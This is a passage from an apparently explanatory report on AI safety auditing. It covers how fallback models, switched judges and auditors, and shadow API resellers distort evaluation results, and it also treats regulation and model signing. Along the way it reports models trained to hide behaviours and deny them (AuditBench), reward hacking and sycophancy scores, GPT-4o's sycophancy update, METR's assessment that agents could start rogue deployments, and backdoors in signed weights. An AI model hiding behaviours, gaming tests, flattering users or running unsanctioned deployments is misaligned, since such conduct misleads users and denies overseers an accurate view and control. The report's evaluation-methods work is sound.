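The 7.4% figure correctly measures how often people who send these prompts to the product get harmful help, because the classifier and the fallback are part of what the company deployed. The 20% figure would be misleading for that purpose. A regulator deciding whether the product is safe to offer would probably want the 7.4% figure. A researcher studying whether training taught the model to refuse needs the 20% figure, as does a company planning to run the same weights without the classifier.

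The auditor also has to specify which product was tested. Anthropic's API blocks a flagged request unless the developer has opted in to a fallback. If the system in the example blocked the 280 flagged prompts, it would comply with 24 of the 400, or 6%. Three accurate reports could therefore list compliance rates of 20%, 7.4% and 6% under the same model name. The two lower rates describe the system only as it was during the audit.

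Readers of a published safety evaluation often can't tell which system it describes. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies. None of the 13 published enough for an outsider to trace a safety evaluation to the system customers use.

### A switched judge

Now suppose the right target answers every prompt, but the judge makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it correctly flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it correctly passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the rate that such a judge will report on average:

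reported rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

A judge with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 76 of the 80 harmful answers and wrongly flags 16 of the 320 refusals, so it reports a harmful rate of 23% (92 of 400). A more lenient judge, with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, flags 64 of the harmful answers and about 3 of the refusals, and reports 16.8%. If the provider replaced the stricter judge with the lenient one between two monthly audits, the target would seem to have become safer by about six percentage points even though it had not changed.

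A change of judge also affects comparisons between targets. The requested model actually complies ten times as often as the fallback. With the stricter judge, the measured compliance rates would be 23% for the requested model and 6.8% for the fallback, a ratio of only about 3.4, because most of the judge's flags on the fallback would be false alarms. With the lenient judge, the rates would be 16.8% and 2.6%, a ratio of about 6.5.

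Real audits have produced larger reversals. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used two judges to score one attack on two older Claude models. The attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet under a ChatGPT judge. Which model appeared more resistant to the attack therefore depended on the judge.

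If the auditor knows the judge's error rates, the formula can be turned round:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the stricter judge this gives (0.23 − 0.05) / 0.9, which is the correct 20%. But the correction works only if the judge in the audit has the same error rates as the judge that was measured. If the lenient judge has silently replaced the stricter one, the auditor will apply the stricter judge's error rates to a reported rate of 16.8% and get 13.1%, which is further from the true 20% than the uncorrected figure.

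Measuring error rates again for each judge requires human labelling. Lee and colleagues calculate that when a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity reports a rate of 30%, estimating the true rate to an interval narrower than ten points takes about 200 human-labelled examples. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) report that scores from *Bloom*, a tool for automated behavioural evaluations, correlate strongly with their hand-labelled judgments. That is reassuring about the judge they checked, but it would not cover another model that answered under the same name.

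A corrected estimate needs far more data when the judge is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the estimate's variance grows as 1/*J*², where *J* is the sensitivity plus the specificity minus 1. The stricter judge has a *J* of 0.9. A judge with 55% sensitivity and 55% specificity has a *J* of 0.1, so this factor makes the variance 81 times as large.

Some safety judges may be unreliable on difficult cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four specialised safety judges with human labels on answers from four open-weight models under several kinds of attack, and many of the judges did little better than chance. The human labels covered only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This excludes most easy refusals, so accuracy over a whole audit would probably be higher.

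The same experiments show that switching the target model can change the judge's error rate. On answers to undisguised requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time for a larger Gemma model. So if a fallback model answers some of the prompts, error rates measured on the requested model's answers may not hold for the fallback's.

### Judges that refuse

A judge can trigger a safety classifier too. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) first used Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge in a set of Petri audits, but it refused so often that they replaced it with a panel of three open-weight models. They made the change openly and for the whole experiment. A pipeline with an automatic retry rule would have changed judges only for the transcripts that Sonnet refused.

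Suppose that, in the example audit, the stricter judge's provider diverts exactly the 80 transcripts with harmful answers to the lenient judge. The lenient judge flags 64 of them, and the stricter judge wrongly flags 16 of the 320 refusals. The audit reports 80 out of 400, which matches the true rate of 20% only because the 16 false flags offset the 16 harmful answers it missed. A fifth of its flags are false. With the same diversion and error rates, a true rate of 40% would be reported as 35%.

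Using several judges limits the effect of a switch in one of them. If three judges that score like the stricter one rate every transcript, and the lenient judge replaces one of them, the average falls by about two points instead of six. However, *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong, so agreement within a panel is weak evidence that its scores are right.

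A better check for switching is to keep a frozen set of old transcripts and mix them into every run. The transcripts can't change, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge or its settings. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) applied the same idea to human judges, who compared answers from pairs of models. For each model, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month, even though the models were frozen. Subtracting the changes measured on other frozen models in the same months reduced the trend to 0.19 points a month.

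The frozen transcripts should be spread through the run, because scoring them all at the start might miss a ten-minute change in the judge later on. Their scores should also be compared separately on each of Petri's scoring dimensions. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a pinned model's moral verdicts in June and August and found that one component of its bias had halved while a related one had stayed exactly the same. Averaging the two could have hidden much of the change.

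### A switched auditor

A judge's mistakes can be measured against human labels, but an auditor's prompts have no equivalent correct answer. The 20% in the example is the target's compliance rate on the prompts one particular auditor wrote. If a fallback auditor writes clumsier prompts, and the target complies with only 8% of them, replacing the auditor for half of the dangerous prompts would lower the reported rate to 14%. Checking the target's name would not reveal the switch, because every answer would still come from the requested target.

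Slater and colleagues measured how much the auditor matters. They had GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 each audit the same two targets as coding agents, with up to 60 turns per audit. One behaviour they looked for was reward hacking, which in this case means using unintended workarounds to complete an impossible coding task. Another was sycophancy, which means supporting a bad change to the code when the user applies pressure. These are the average scores on Petri's scale from 1 to 10, with 20 audits behind each:

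| Target | Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor | Grok 4.5 as auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Reward hacking | 1.70 | 4.78 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Reward hacking | 1.68 | 3.85 |
| Grok 4.5 | Sycophancy | 3.35 | 2.35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Sycophancy | 5.70 | 7.40 |

With GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor, DeepSeek and Grok seem equally unlikely to reward hack. With Grok as auditor, both do it much more. If the auditor changed between the two targets, the switch could therefore determine which one looked worse. DeepSeek would score higher, at 3.85 against 1.70, if Grok audited DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Sol audited Grok. If the auditors were swapped, Grok would score higher, at 4.78 against 1.68.

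A more capable model can be the weaker auditor. Slater and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Sol for its frontier capability and Grok for having fewer guardrails, yet GPT-5.6 Sol elicited less reward hacking. It got a slightly higher sycophancy score from Grok, but with 20 audits each, that difference could be chance. The two auditors also ran at different reasoning settings, which may have caused some of the gaps in the table.

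An audit's scores also depend on what the auditor reads. When Grok audited itself, giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration cut the reward-hacking score from 4.78 to 1.32. Giving it transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour and the abstract of a related benchmark raised the score to 9.07, with most of the increase coming from the abstract. The auditor's name is therefore not enough to reproduce an audit, even if it reliably refers to one model.

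Auditors can also refuse or break down. In the tests of whether targets follow harmful instructions, the provider flagged requests from the auditor GPT-5.6 Sol as a possible cybersecurity risk only when it lacked the codebase. Slater and colleagues excluded GPT-5.6 Sol from that analysis. If a fallback model had silently taken over whenever it refused, they would have compared GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the codebase against a different model without access, and might have attributed the difference to the codebase.

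In one sycophancy audit, Grok, the auditor, wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so the audit never took place and the run got the lowest possible score. That failure lowered the average for its group of 20 from about 7.7 to 7.4. Recording an auditor's failure as good behavior by the target will tend to make targets look safer than they are.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an auditor misses. The researchers trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and to avoid admitting it. An investigating agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was hidden. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat tools and in 58.0% with the best extra tool.

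Claude Haiku 4.5 was the investigator throughout, so those figures don't compare auditor models. But a clean result can mean little, since even the best version of the agent missed the behaviour in 42% of runs, and the version with ordinary tools missed it in 64.5%. The agent's tools also affected which behaviours it found. When it could read summaries of Petri transcripts, it identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

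Replaying saved prompts removes the auditor from a comparison if each test is a single prompt. In a longer conversation, the auditor reacts to what the target wrote, so a script saved from one target may make no sense with another. Slater and colleagues instead suggest trying several auditors before the main study. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used two auditors throughout, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each with the same 181 starting instructions. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 then scored every transcript, which gave 1,086 scores per target.

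If one auditor were switched to a different model, its results would probably diverge from the other's, and the difference would be visible in a log that kept the two sets separate. This protection is incomplete because GPT-5.1 both wrote the prompts behind 543 of the 1,086 scores and judged another 181 transcripts, so a change to that model could have affected two-thirds of the scores.

### What researchers got from shadow APIs

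Zhang and colleagues looked for switched targets in real research by studying unofficial resellers, or shadow APIs. They began with 2,113 papers from two major 2024 conferences whose code was public. Of these, 92 projects used language-model APIs, and 21 of those used at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for the same web addresses and identified 17 services that appeared in 187 papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services. Four have since closed, so nobody can repeat experiments through them.

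Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints, eight models on each of three popular services. The fingerprinting method LLMmap matched eleven endpoints (45.83%) to a different model from the one advertised, and three more to the right model but at an unusually large distance.

Some of the mismatches look like attempts to save money. On one service, GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. On two services, a DeepSeek model that reasons before answering matched one that doesn't. But on another endpoint, GPT-5-mini matched the more expensive GPT-5, which is hard to explain as cost-cutting.

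The GPT-5 endpoints on two services matched GLM-4-9B, another small open-weight model. But their accuracy on competition mathematics was only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official API's, a much smaller gap than a model of that size would produce. Either the fingerprint was wrong or the services sent the mathematics questions to a better model. In a controlled test with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the endpoints that served the advertised model and missed 5% of substitutions, so fingerprinting error alone is unlikely to explain all 11 mismatches, though it could explain one or two.

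The largest fall in accuracy came from endpoints that passed the identity check. On MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three services. The fingerprint matched Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three, which suggests that the model was degraded rather than replaced. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money.

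That explanation is uncertain. Gao and colleagues' MMD test detected no difference between the same endpoints and Google's API on competition mathematics, where less reasoning should have had a large effect. It is also odd that three separately run services fell to almost the same score. They may have shared a supplier or passed on some setting incorrectly in the same way.

The services gave more harmful answers than the official APIs in some safety tests and less harmful answers in others. Zhang and colleagues sent harmful requests disguised by four known attacks and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. Under an attack that reverses the letters in each sentence, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 on Google's API and 0.67 to 0.68 on the three services. A safety researcher who used one of those services would have underestimated how harmful the real model's answers are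 under this attack.

The evidence for higher harmfulness is weaker. For GPT-5-mini, one service scored 0.04 under another attack, compared with an official score of 0.02. The test had 100 requests, so a couple of answers could account for the difference.

A normal score doesn't show that the right model answered, either. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B directly on a set of graduate-level science questions, and it scored 42.9%, compared with 44.6% for GPT-4o-mini. The gap was obvious only on competition mathematics, at 3.3% to 14.4%. In an audit that used only the science questions, one model could have replaced the other without visibly changing the result.

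The study is strong evidence that a shadow API can give results the official API doesn't reproduce, but it doesn't establish that the 187 papers are wrong. The researchers tested three of the 17 services, didn't repeat the papers' experiments, and made no claim about the operators' intentions.

### Recording fallbacks in Inspect

Evaluation software can do much of the record-keeping for switches that the provider reports. Inspect is an open-source framework for running AI evaluations. *Fallbacks*, a page of Inspect's documentation from the UK AI Security Institute, explains how the framework handles models that decline a request.

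By default, Inspect treats a refusal as an answer. Suppose Fable 5 is taking a test of 100 hacking tasks and its classifier blocks 30 of them. Unless the agent is set to retry, it stops, and Inspect scores the unfinished task, usually as zero, the same score as a task the model tried and failed. If the model solves 60% of the 70 tasks it can attempt, it scores 42% overall, and the score alone doesn't show whether the missing points come from lack of skill or from the classifier.

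In a safety audit the same default makes the target look better, because an answer that the classifier blocked counts as a refusal by the model. Inspect stores the stop reason (`content_filter`) and, where available, the policy area that triggered the classifier. An analyst who knows to check these fields can tell which zero scores came from the classifier and which came from the model.

The option `fail_on_refusal` makes refusals harder to overlook. It turns each one into an error that names the model, its role in the evaluation and the category of refusal. Several details affect how it works in practice:

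- Inspect normally stops the whole evaluation at the first error. To record the failed items and continue, the user has to change that setting too.
- If the agent may retry refusals, the item fails only when every retry in a step has also met a refusal.
- The option can apply to judges as well as targets, and users can set it separately for each role.
- Some agent software catches every error around its model calls. If it runs in the same process as Inspect, it can swallow the refusal error before Inspect marks the item as failed.

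Continuing without the failed items brings back the problem of the 120 remaining prompts. The error messages identify the missing items, but the rest are still a selected set.

Alternatively, the user can name up to three fallback models with the option `fallback_models`. When the requested model's classifier declines a request, Anthropic's servers try the fallbacks in order. Inspect records what happened at two levels. For each generation, meaning one response from a model, it stores the requested model, the served model and Anthropic's record of the attempts. It does this even for sticky routing, which it records as a fallback with an empty list of handoffs.

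For each sample (one test item), Inspect adds up the fallbacks from every part of the evaluation, including the judge. The total appears in the `fallbacks` column, so an analyst can list all the affected samples with a single filter. In the example audit, this filter would separate the 280 diverted prompts from the 120 that the requested model answered, and the auditor could report each group's compliance rate next to the overall 7.4%.

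The totals group fallbacks by requested and served model, not by role. If Fable 5 is both target and judge, a total of one fallback to Opus doesn't show whether Opus wrote the answer or scored it. The analyst has to check the records of individual generations to find out.

It can also be harder to find out why a fallback happened than to detect it. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's API doesn't return the refusal category once a fallback model has answered, although Anthropic's example of such a response includes one. An auditor who wants to sort diverted prompts by subject should therefore check whether responses include the category before starting the main run.

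Inspect's fallback option works only with Anthropic's own API. If a user requests Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud service, or in batch mode, Inspect shows a warning and ignores the option. The `fallbacks` column would also stay at zero if a reseller silently sent the dangerous prompts to a cheaper model.

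## Whether a finding still holds later or on another host

An audit can record every switch correctly and still be out of date when somebody relies on it. Ristea and Mavroudis describe three ways people reuse a finding about a hosted model: another laboratory repeats the evaluation, a regulator relies on a certification months after issuing it, or a customer applies the finding to a copy of the model on a different host. All of them need to know whether they have the same system the original auditor tested.

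### Repeating a published evaluation

A failed replication points to a mistake or a difference in method only if the model's name still refers to the configuration that the original researchers tested. If the name now refers to a different configuration, both results could be right.

GPT-4o's sycophancy update shows how many systems one name can cover in a week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives enough dates to reconstruct what answered as GPT-4o in ChatGPT:

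| Date in 2025 | What answered as GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Before 24 April | The previous version |
| 24–25 April | The previous version or the update, as the rollout spread |
| 26–27 April | The update |
| Late on 27 April | The update, with a revised system prompt |
| 28–29 April | The update or the previous version, as the rollback spread |
| After the rollback | The previous version |

Tests of GPT-4o on Saturday 26 April and early the following Monday would have reached the same new model but with different system prompts.

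OpenAI's explanations also involved different parts of the configuration. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its later account suggested that several training changes had combined, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, quoted by Willison, wrote that the company had launched with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects". These explanations are compatible, but an outsider who had recorded only the model's name couldn't have tested any of them.

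Ristea and Mavroudis write that the update made earlier evaluations of GPT-4o invalid. OpenAI's account supports a narrower conclusion, because it covers only ChatGPT and doesn't mention the dated snapshots in the API. OpenAI also says it returned traffic to the previous version, so an evaluation from early April probably described the served model again by the end of the month. Only the evaluations run during the update tested a version that OpenAI then withdrew permanently.

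A stable model name wouldn't make every evaluation repeatable either. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, said in October 2026 that a better harness (the software that turns a model into an agent) could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), reproducing a test may also require access to the weights.

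### Relying on a certification

A regulator that certifies a model will later want to know whether the deployed system is still the one it certified. A stable reference to the certified model lets the regulator check this and decide whether the certification stands or needs renewing. The model's name isn't enough, because the model behind it may have changed without anyone declaring it, and the certification may have lapsed as a result.

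A finding made before a model's release may not hold for the released version. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, so an early one may have different weights from the released model. A launch candidate is much closer to the product, but it may still lack the filters and system prompt that customers get.

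The certifier also has to decide in advance which changes matter to the claim. Otherwise a certificate tied to an attestation measurement could lapse with every routine software patch.

Ristea and Mavroudis use xAI's Grok as their example of a broken audit trail. In late December 2025, reports said that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, and a coalition of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that nobody could definitively tell the version that produced the images from the version xAI deployed as a remedy.

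Public statements about Grok suggest that the model version is only part of what someone needs to know to tell whether a finding still holds. In January 2026 the social network X, which offers Grok to its users, announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that it would block users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal. Neither measure requires new weights, so a regulator checking the remedy couldn't rely on the model version alone. It would also need to know which restrictions applied in its own country on a given date.

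Regulators can also demand records that researchers can't. The Commission had already ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. It is not known whether those documents identify the configuration that produced each image, but the Commission may still be able to determine it.

### Carrying a finding to another host

A customer may want to rely on a published evaluation but use the model through a different company, such as Microsoft's Azure for an OpenAI model or an independent host for an open-weight one. The model may have the same name on both hosts even if one of them has compressed it, distilled it into a smaller model, weakened its guardrails or changed it in ways that make answers longer and so more expensive. If both hosts identified the exact weights and configuration they served, the customer could compare them and see whether the finding carried over.

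Matching weights are enough for some findings to hold on another host, but not for others. In the example audit, the 20% compliance rate described the requested model, and the 7.4% rate described the product with its classifier and fallback. On a host with the same weights and no classifier, the 20% rate should roughly hold, but the 7.4% rate won't.

The same audit script can give different results on two hosts even when both have the classifier. Inspect ignores its fallback option when a script requests Claude through a cloud company, so the classifier would block the flagged prompts and the audit would report 6%. The researcher might conclude that the cloud company serves a safer model.

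### When to audit again

An auditor who can't verify the configuration directly has to decide when to repeat the audit. The simplest policy is a fixed schedule. The example audit needs 3,000 model requests per run, so a weekly schedule would need 156,000 a year, even if nothing changed. Less frequent audits use fewer requests but can miss short episodes. GPT-4o's update lasted about five days, so a one-day audit every 30 days would have had roughly a one in six chance of taking place during it.

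Questions whose answers change more slowly are better rechecked on a schedule. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start "rogue deployments", which run without the company's knowledge or permission. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, concluded that the agents plausibly could on a small scale, but couldn't make the deployments highly robust. It expected the risk to grow substantially within months and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. A reader in November therefore had a finding from February to March that METR had expected to go out of date.

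An auditor can use a monitor to decide when a new audit is worth paying for. Hourly log-probability tracking would cost only cents a year, but a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every hour, would raise about 438 false alarms a year on an unchanged model. To limit false alarms to one a year, each test would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 9,000. OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` would not work as a trigger because it changes constantly even when the model name stays the same.

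Monitors also miss changes that don't affect the responses to their test prompts. A monitor that sends only the letter "x" will never trigger a cybersecurity classifier, so it can't detect when that classifier becomes stricter. Similarly, OpenAI's offline evaluations and small user trials looked good before the GPT-4o update, but no deployment evaluation measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

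A provider that knows the test prompts could tune a new configuration to answer them as the old one did. Ristea and Mavroudis propose splitting the prompts into a public set, which anyone can use to check the result, and a private set, which the auditor changes over time. If answers to the public prompts stay the same while answers to the private ones shift, the provider may have tuned the new configuration to the public set.

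Waiting for the provider to declare a change takes almost no effort, but it depends on the provider recognising which changes matter. OpenAI didn't proactively announce the GPT-4o update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It later admitted that it had said too little in its release notes and promised to announce even subtle updates in future. Declarations can also cause unnecessary work. DeepSeek announced the V4 Pro rerouting but never carried it out, so an auditor who prepared a new audit right after the announcement would not have needed it.

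Declared changes work better when the reviewer and the company agree on what is changing. METR (2026) published both an original and an updated review of part of Anthropic's February risk report because Anthropic planned to revise the report. METR promised to publish another update if changes in the final text materially affected its opinions.

These policies fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. An auditor could investigate each declared change, run a lightweight monitor between declared changes, and occasionally repeat the whole audit to look for changes that the declarations and the monitor missed.

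### Assessors inside the company

An assessor inside the company can see records that no outside test reveals. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, the safety lab Apollo Research (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint is too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release, and many depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model.

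On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, with access similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings and Anthropic can't veto them, but Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories and decides what falls within them.

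Those redactions have already been extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its highest-level conclusions and describe what was missing. The assessment also says Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which sounds broader than a set of predefined categories.

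METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion document, ties its findings to a clear date. It agrees that catastrophic risks from the "July 15th models" were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can see from the date that they shouldn't apply these findings to later models, but the date doesn't help them check which model is answering their own requests.

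OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. They also can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or they establish it independently.

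Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce says the pilot is "not comparable" to employee-like access. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI declined. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

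In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. A month before the OpenAI agreements, Stan (2026) reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies wanted significant control over publication because they were worried about trade secrets.

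Whether findings can be reused depends as much on what assessors examine as on how much access they have. OpenAI says its initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards "during training and internal use". An assessor with access to the right records could confirm that the released model is the one they tested, and check again after each update. OpenAI's description of these first assessments doesn't include such checks, and the Apollo and Transluce teams will leave after a few months.

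| When to reassess | Main cost | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| On a schedule | A full audit each time, even without a change | Changes that begin and end between audits |
| When a monitor detects a change | Cheap tests, plus an audit after each alarm | Changes that the test prompts don't reach |
| When the provider declares a change | Reading notices, plus an audit after relevant ones | Undeclared changes |
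| Continuously, from inside the company | Skilled staff and the company's cooperation | Anything outside the agreed scope; readers may not see the evidence |

### Retired models and archived transcripts

After a provider retires a hosted model, no audit policy can help outsiders test earlier claims about it with new prompts, even though those claims may still be true.

A retired model's weights may still exist. Anyone who saved an open-weight model can still run it, though the host's filters and system prompt may be gone. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic could rerun an old test or let an assessor do so, but outsiders would need its cooperation.

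Archived transcripts keep part of the evidence available. Suppose the example audit reported that a retired model complied with 80 of 400 dangerous prompts. A later researcher with the transcripts could:

- have people or a better judge score all 400 answers again
- check whether the prompts were as dangerous as the audit claimed
- look for signs that a fallback model wrote some of the answers, if the archive includes the provider's metadata

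The researcher couldn't find out whether the model would have refused the same requests in plainer language. If the auditor sent each prompt only once, the researcher also couldn't find out how much the model's answers varied between attempts. New scores also can't correct for a badly chosen set of prompts.

An archive can also serve as a reference sample if a company claims to offer the retired model. The researcher would send the old prompts to the new service and compare the answers statistically. This is difficult if the archive has only one answer per prompt, and a mismatch could come from different settings. An auditor who expects a model to disappear should therefore record the settings and collect several answers to some harmless prompts while the model is still available.

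### What the law requires

None of the laws discussed here expressly requires a provider to name the served model in every response. They impose duties concerning systems, documents, misleading claims and evidence, and their connection to model identity often has to be inferred.

For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a record of the served model. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically, and providers and users must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Providers must also keep technical documentation for ten years, and it must identify the system's version and describe relevant changes over its lifetime. Article 12 doesn't list the served model among the events to log, but one purpose of the logs is to help identify situations that may lead to a "substantial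 modification", which seems hard to do if they don't record a change in the underlying model.

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial only if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it affects either compliance or the system's intended purpose. For many high-risk systems, the provider does the assessment itself. A certificate from an outside body lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system. By comparison, `deepseek-chat` went through ten releases in nineteen months.

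Ristea and Mavroudis infer that the Act assumes an audit stays informative until somebody declares a change. That is a fair reading of how the rules fit together, but the text does not state it explicitly. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. Anyone relying on these provisions should check which date applies.

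Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which began to apply in August 2025. Article 53 requires most of them to keep technical documentation up to date, supply it to regulators on request, and give information to companies that build on the model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, further development by the same provider after the main training run generally belongs to the same model's lifecycle. One "model" in this sense can therefore include many snapshots, which makes it too broad a unit for repeating a test.

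California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most compute-intensive models. Ristea and Mavroudis summarise it as requiring developers to disclose and justify any "substantial modification" to an AI system, but this combines two separate duties. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A large developer must publish a justification when it materially changes its safety framework, the document that explains how it manages catastrophic risks.

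SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", so it's debatable whether an update like GPT-4o's would qualify, and the developer makes the first judgement. The required report includes the release date and intended uses, but no hash or other identifier that an outsider could use to match the report to a served model. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models.

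A more general US rule, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, prohibits deceptive practices, which the Commission interprets as representations or omissions that are material and likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. Companies also need a reasonable basis for objective claims about performance. Neither requirement is specific to model names, but a reseller that charged for Fable 5 and secretly served a cheap substitute would easily count as deceptive. A provider that disclosed its routing only in its technical documentation would be a harder case, because it would depend on what customers understood and whether the difference mattered to them.

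In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party offering an item as evidence to produce enough evidence to support its claim about what the item is. One way to do this is to describe a process or system and show that it produces an accurate result. Because the proof required depends on the claim, a company could authenticate a transcript as the text its pipeline received on a certain day without knowing which model wrote it. If the company claims that Fable 5 wrote the transcript, but its log records only the requested model, the other side can object that a different model may have answered.

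Rule 902 allows a qualified person to certify some electronic records in writing instead of testifying in court. For copied data, the certificate can rely on a hash to show that the copy matches the original. A matching hash would help show that nobody had altered an archived transcript since the company computed the hash, but it would not show which model wrote the answers.

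## Software supply-chain practices applied to models

Most programs contain code that their developers didn't write, so programmers have ways to check that a component is the one they meant to use. They sign files, record how each file was made, list a product's components and fix the exact version of each one. These practices carry over fairly well to a model that the user downloads, but badly to a model behind an API, because the customer never receives the files.

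### Signing a set of weight files

A hash can show that two files are the same, but not who made them. If an attacker replaces both a file on a website and the hash listed next to it, the new file and hash still match. A digital signature solves this problem because the publisher creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, which can't create signatures.

A large model usually consists of many files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which converts text into tokens. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that covers all of them with one signature. (OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation.) The signing program hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. It stores the signature separately, so the model's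 files don't have to change.

The verifier recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature. An attacker who changed a weight would have to update the manifest to match, which would invalidate the signature.

The verifier also has to specify whose signature to expect, because a reseller could sign a cheap model with its own key and the signature would be valid. The command that checks a signature made through Sigstore, an open-source signing system, therefore takes the signer's identity and the service that verified it, as well as the model and the signature file.

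With Sigstore, publishers also don't have to protect a private key for years. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the training job is identified by a login token and receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a log. A company that monitors this log can notice if a rogue insider signs a model in its name.

OpenSSF recommends checking signatures when a model reaches a model hub, when a developer selects it for an application, and when someone uses it as the input for another model. The last check is necessary because fine-tuning or compressing a model produces new files that the original signature doesn't cover. A host that compresses a model can sign the result, but unless it also documents the conversion, customers have to trust its claim about which model it started from.

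Google (2023) proposed using Sigstore to sign models in October 2023, and the OpenSSF format followed in June 2025. Sigstore's *Releases* lists version 1.1.1 of the signing library, which was out by December 2025. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the format, reports that NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle are "actively adopting" it, but many of their models may still be unsigned.

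A valid signature shows that a model's files haven't changed since the publisher signed them, but the model may still be unsafe. Someone may have trained in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a rare trigger activates, before the files were signed.

### Recording how the weights were made

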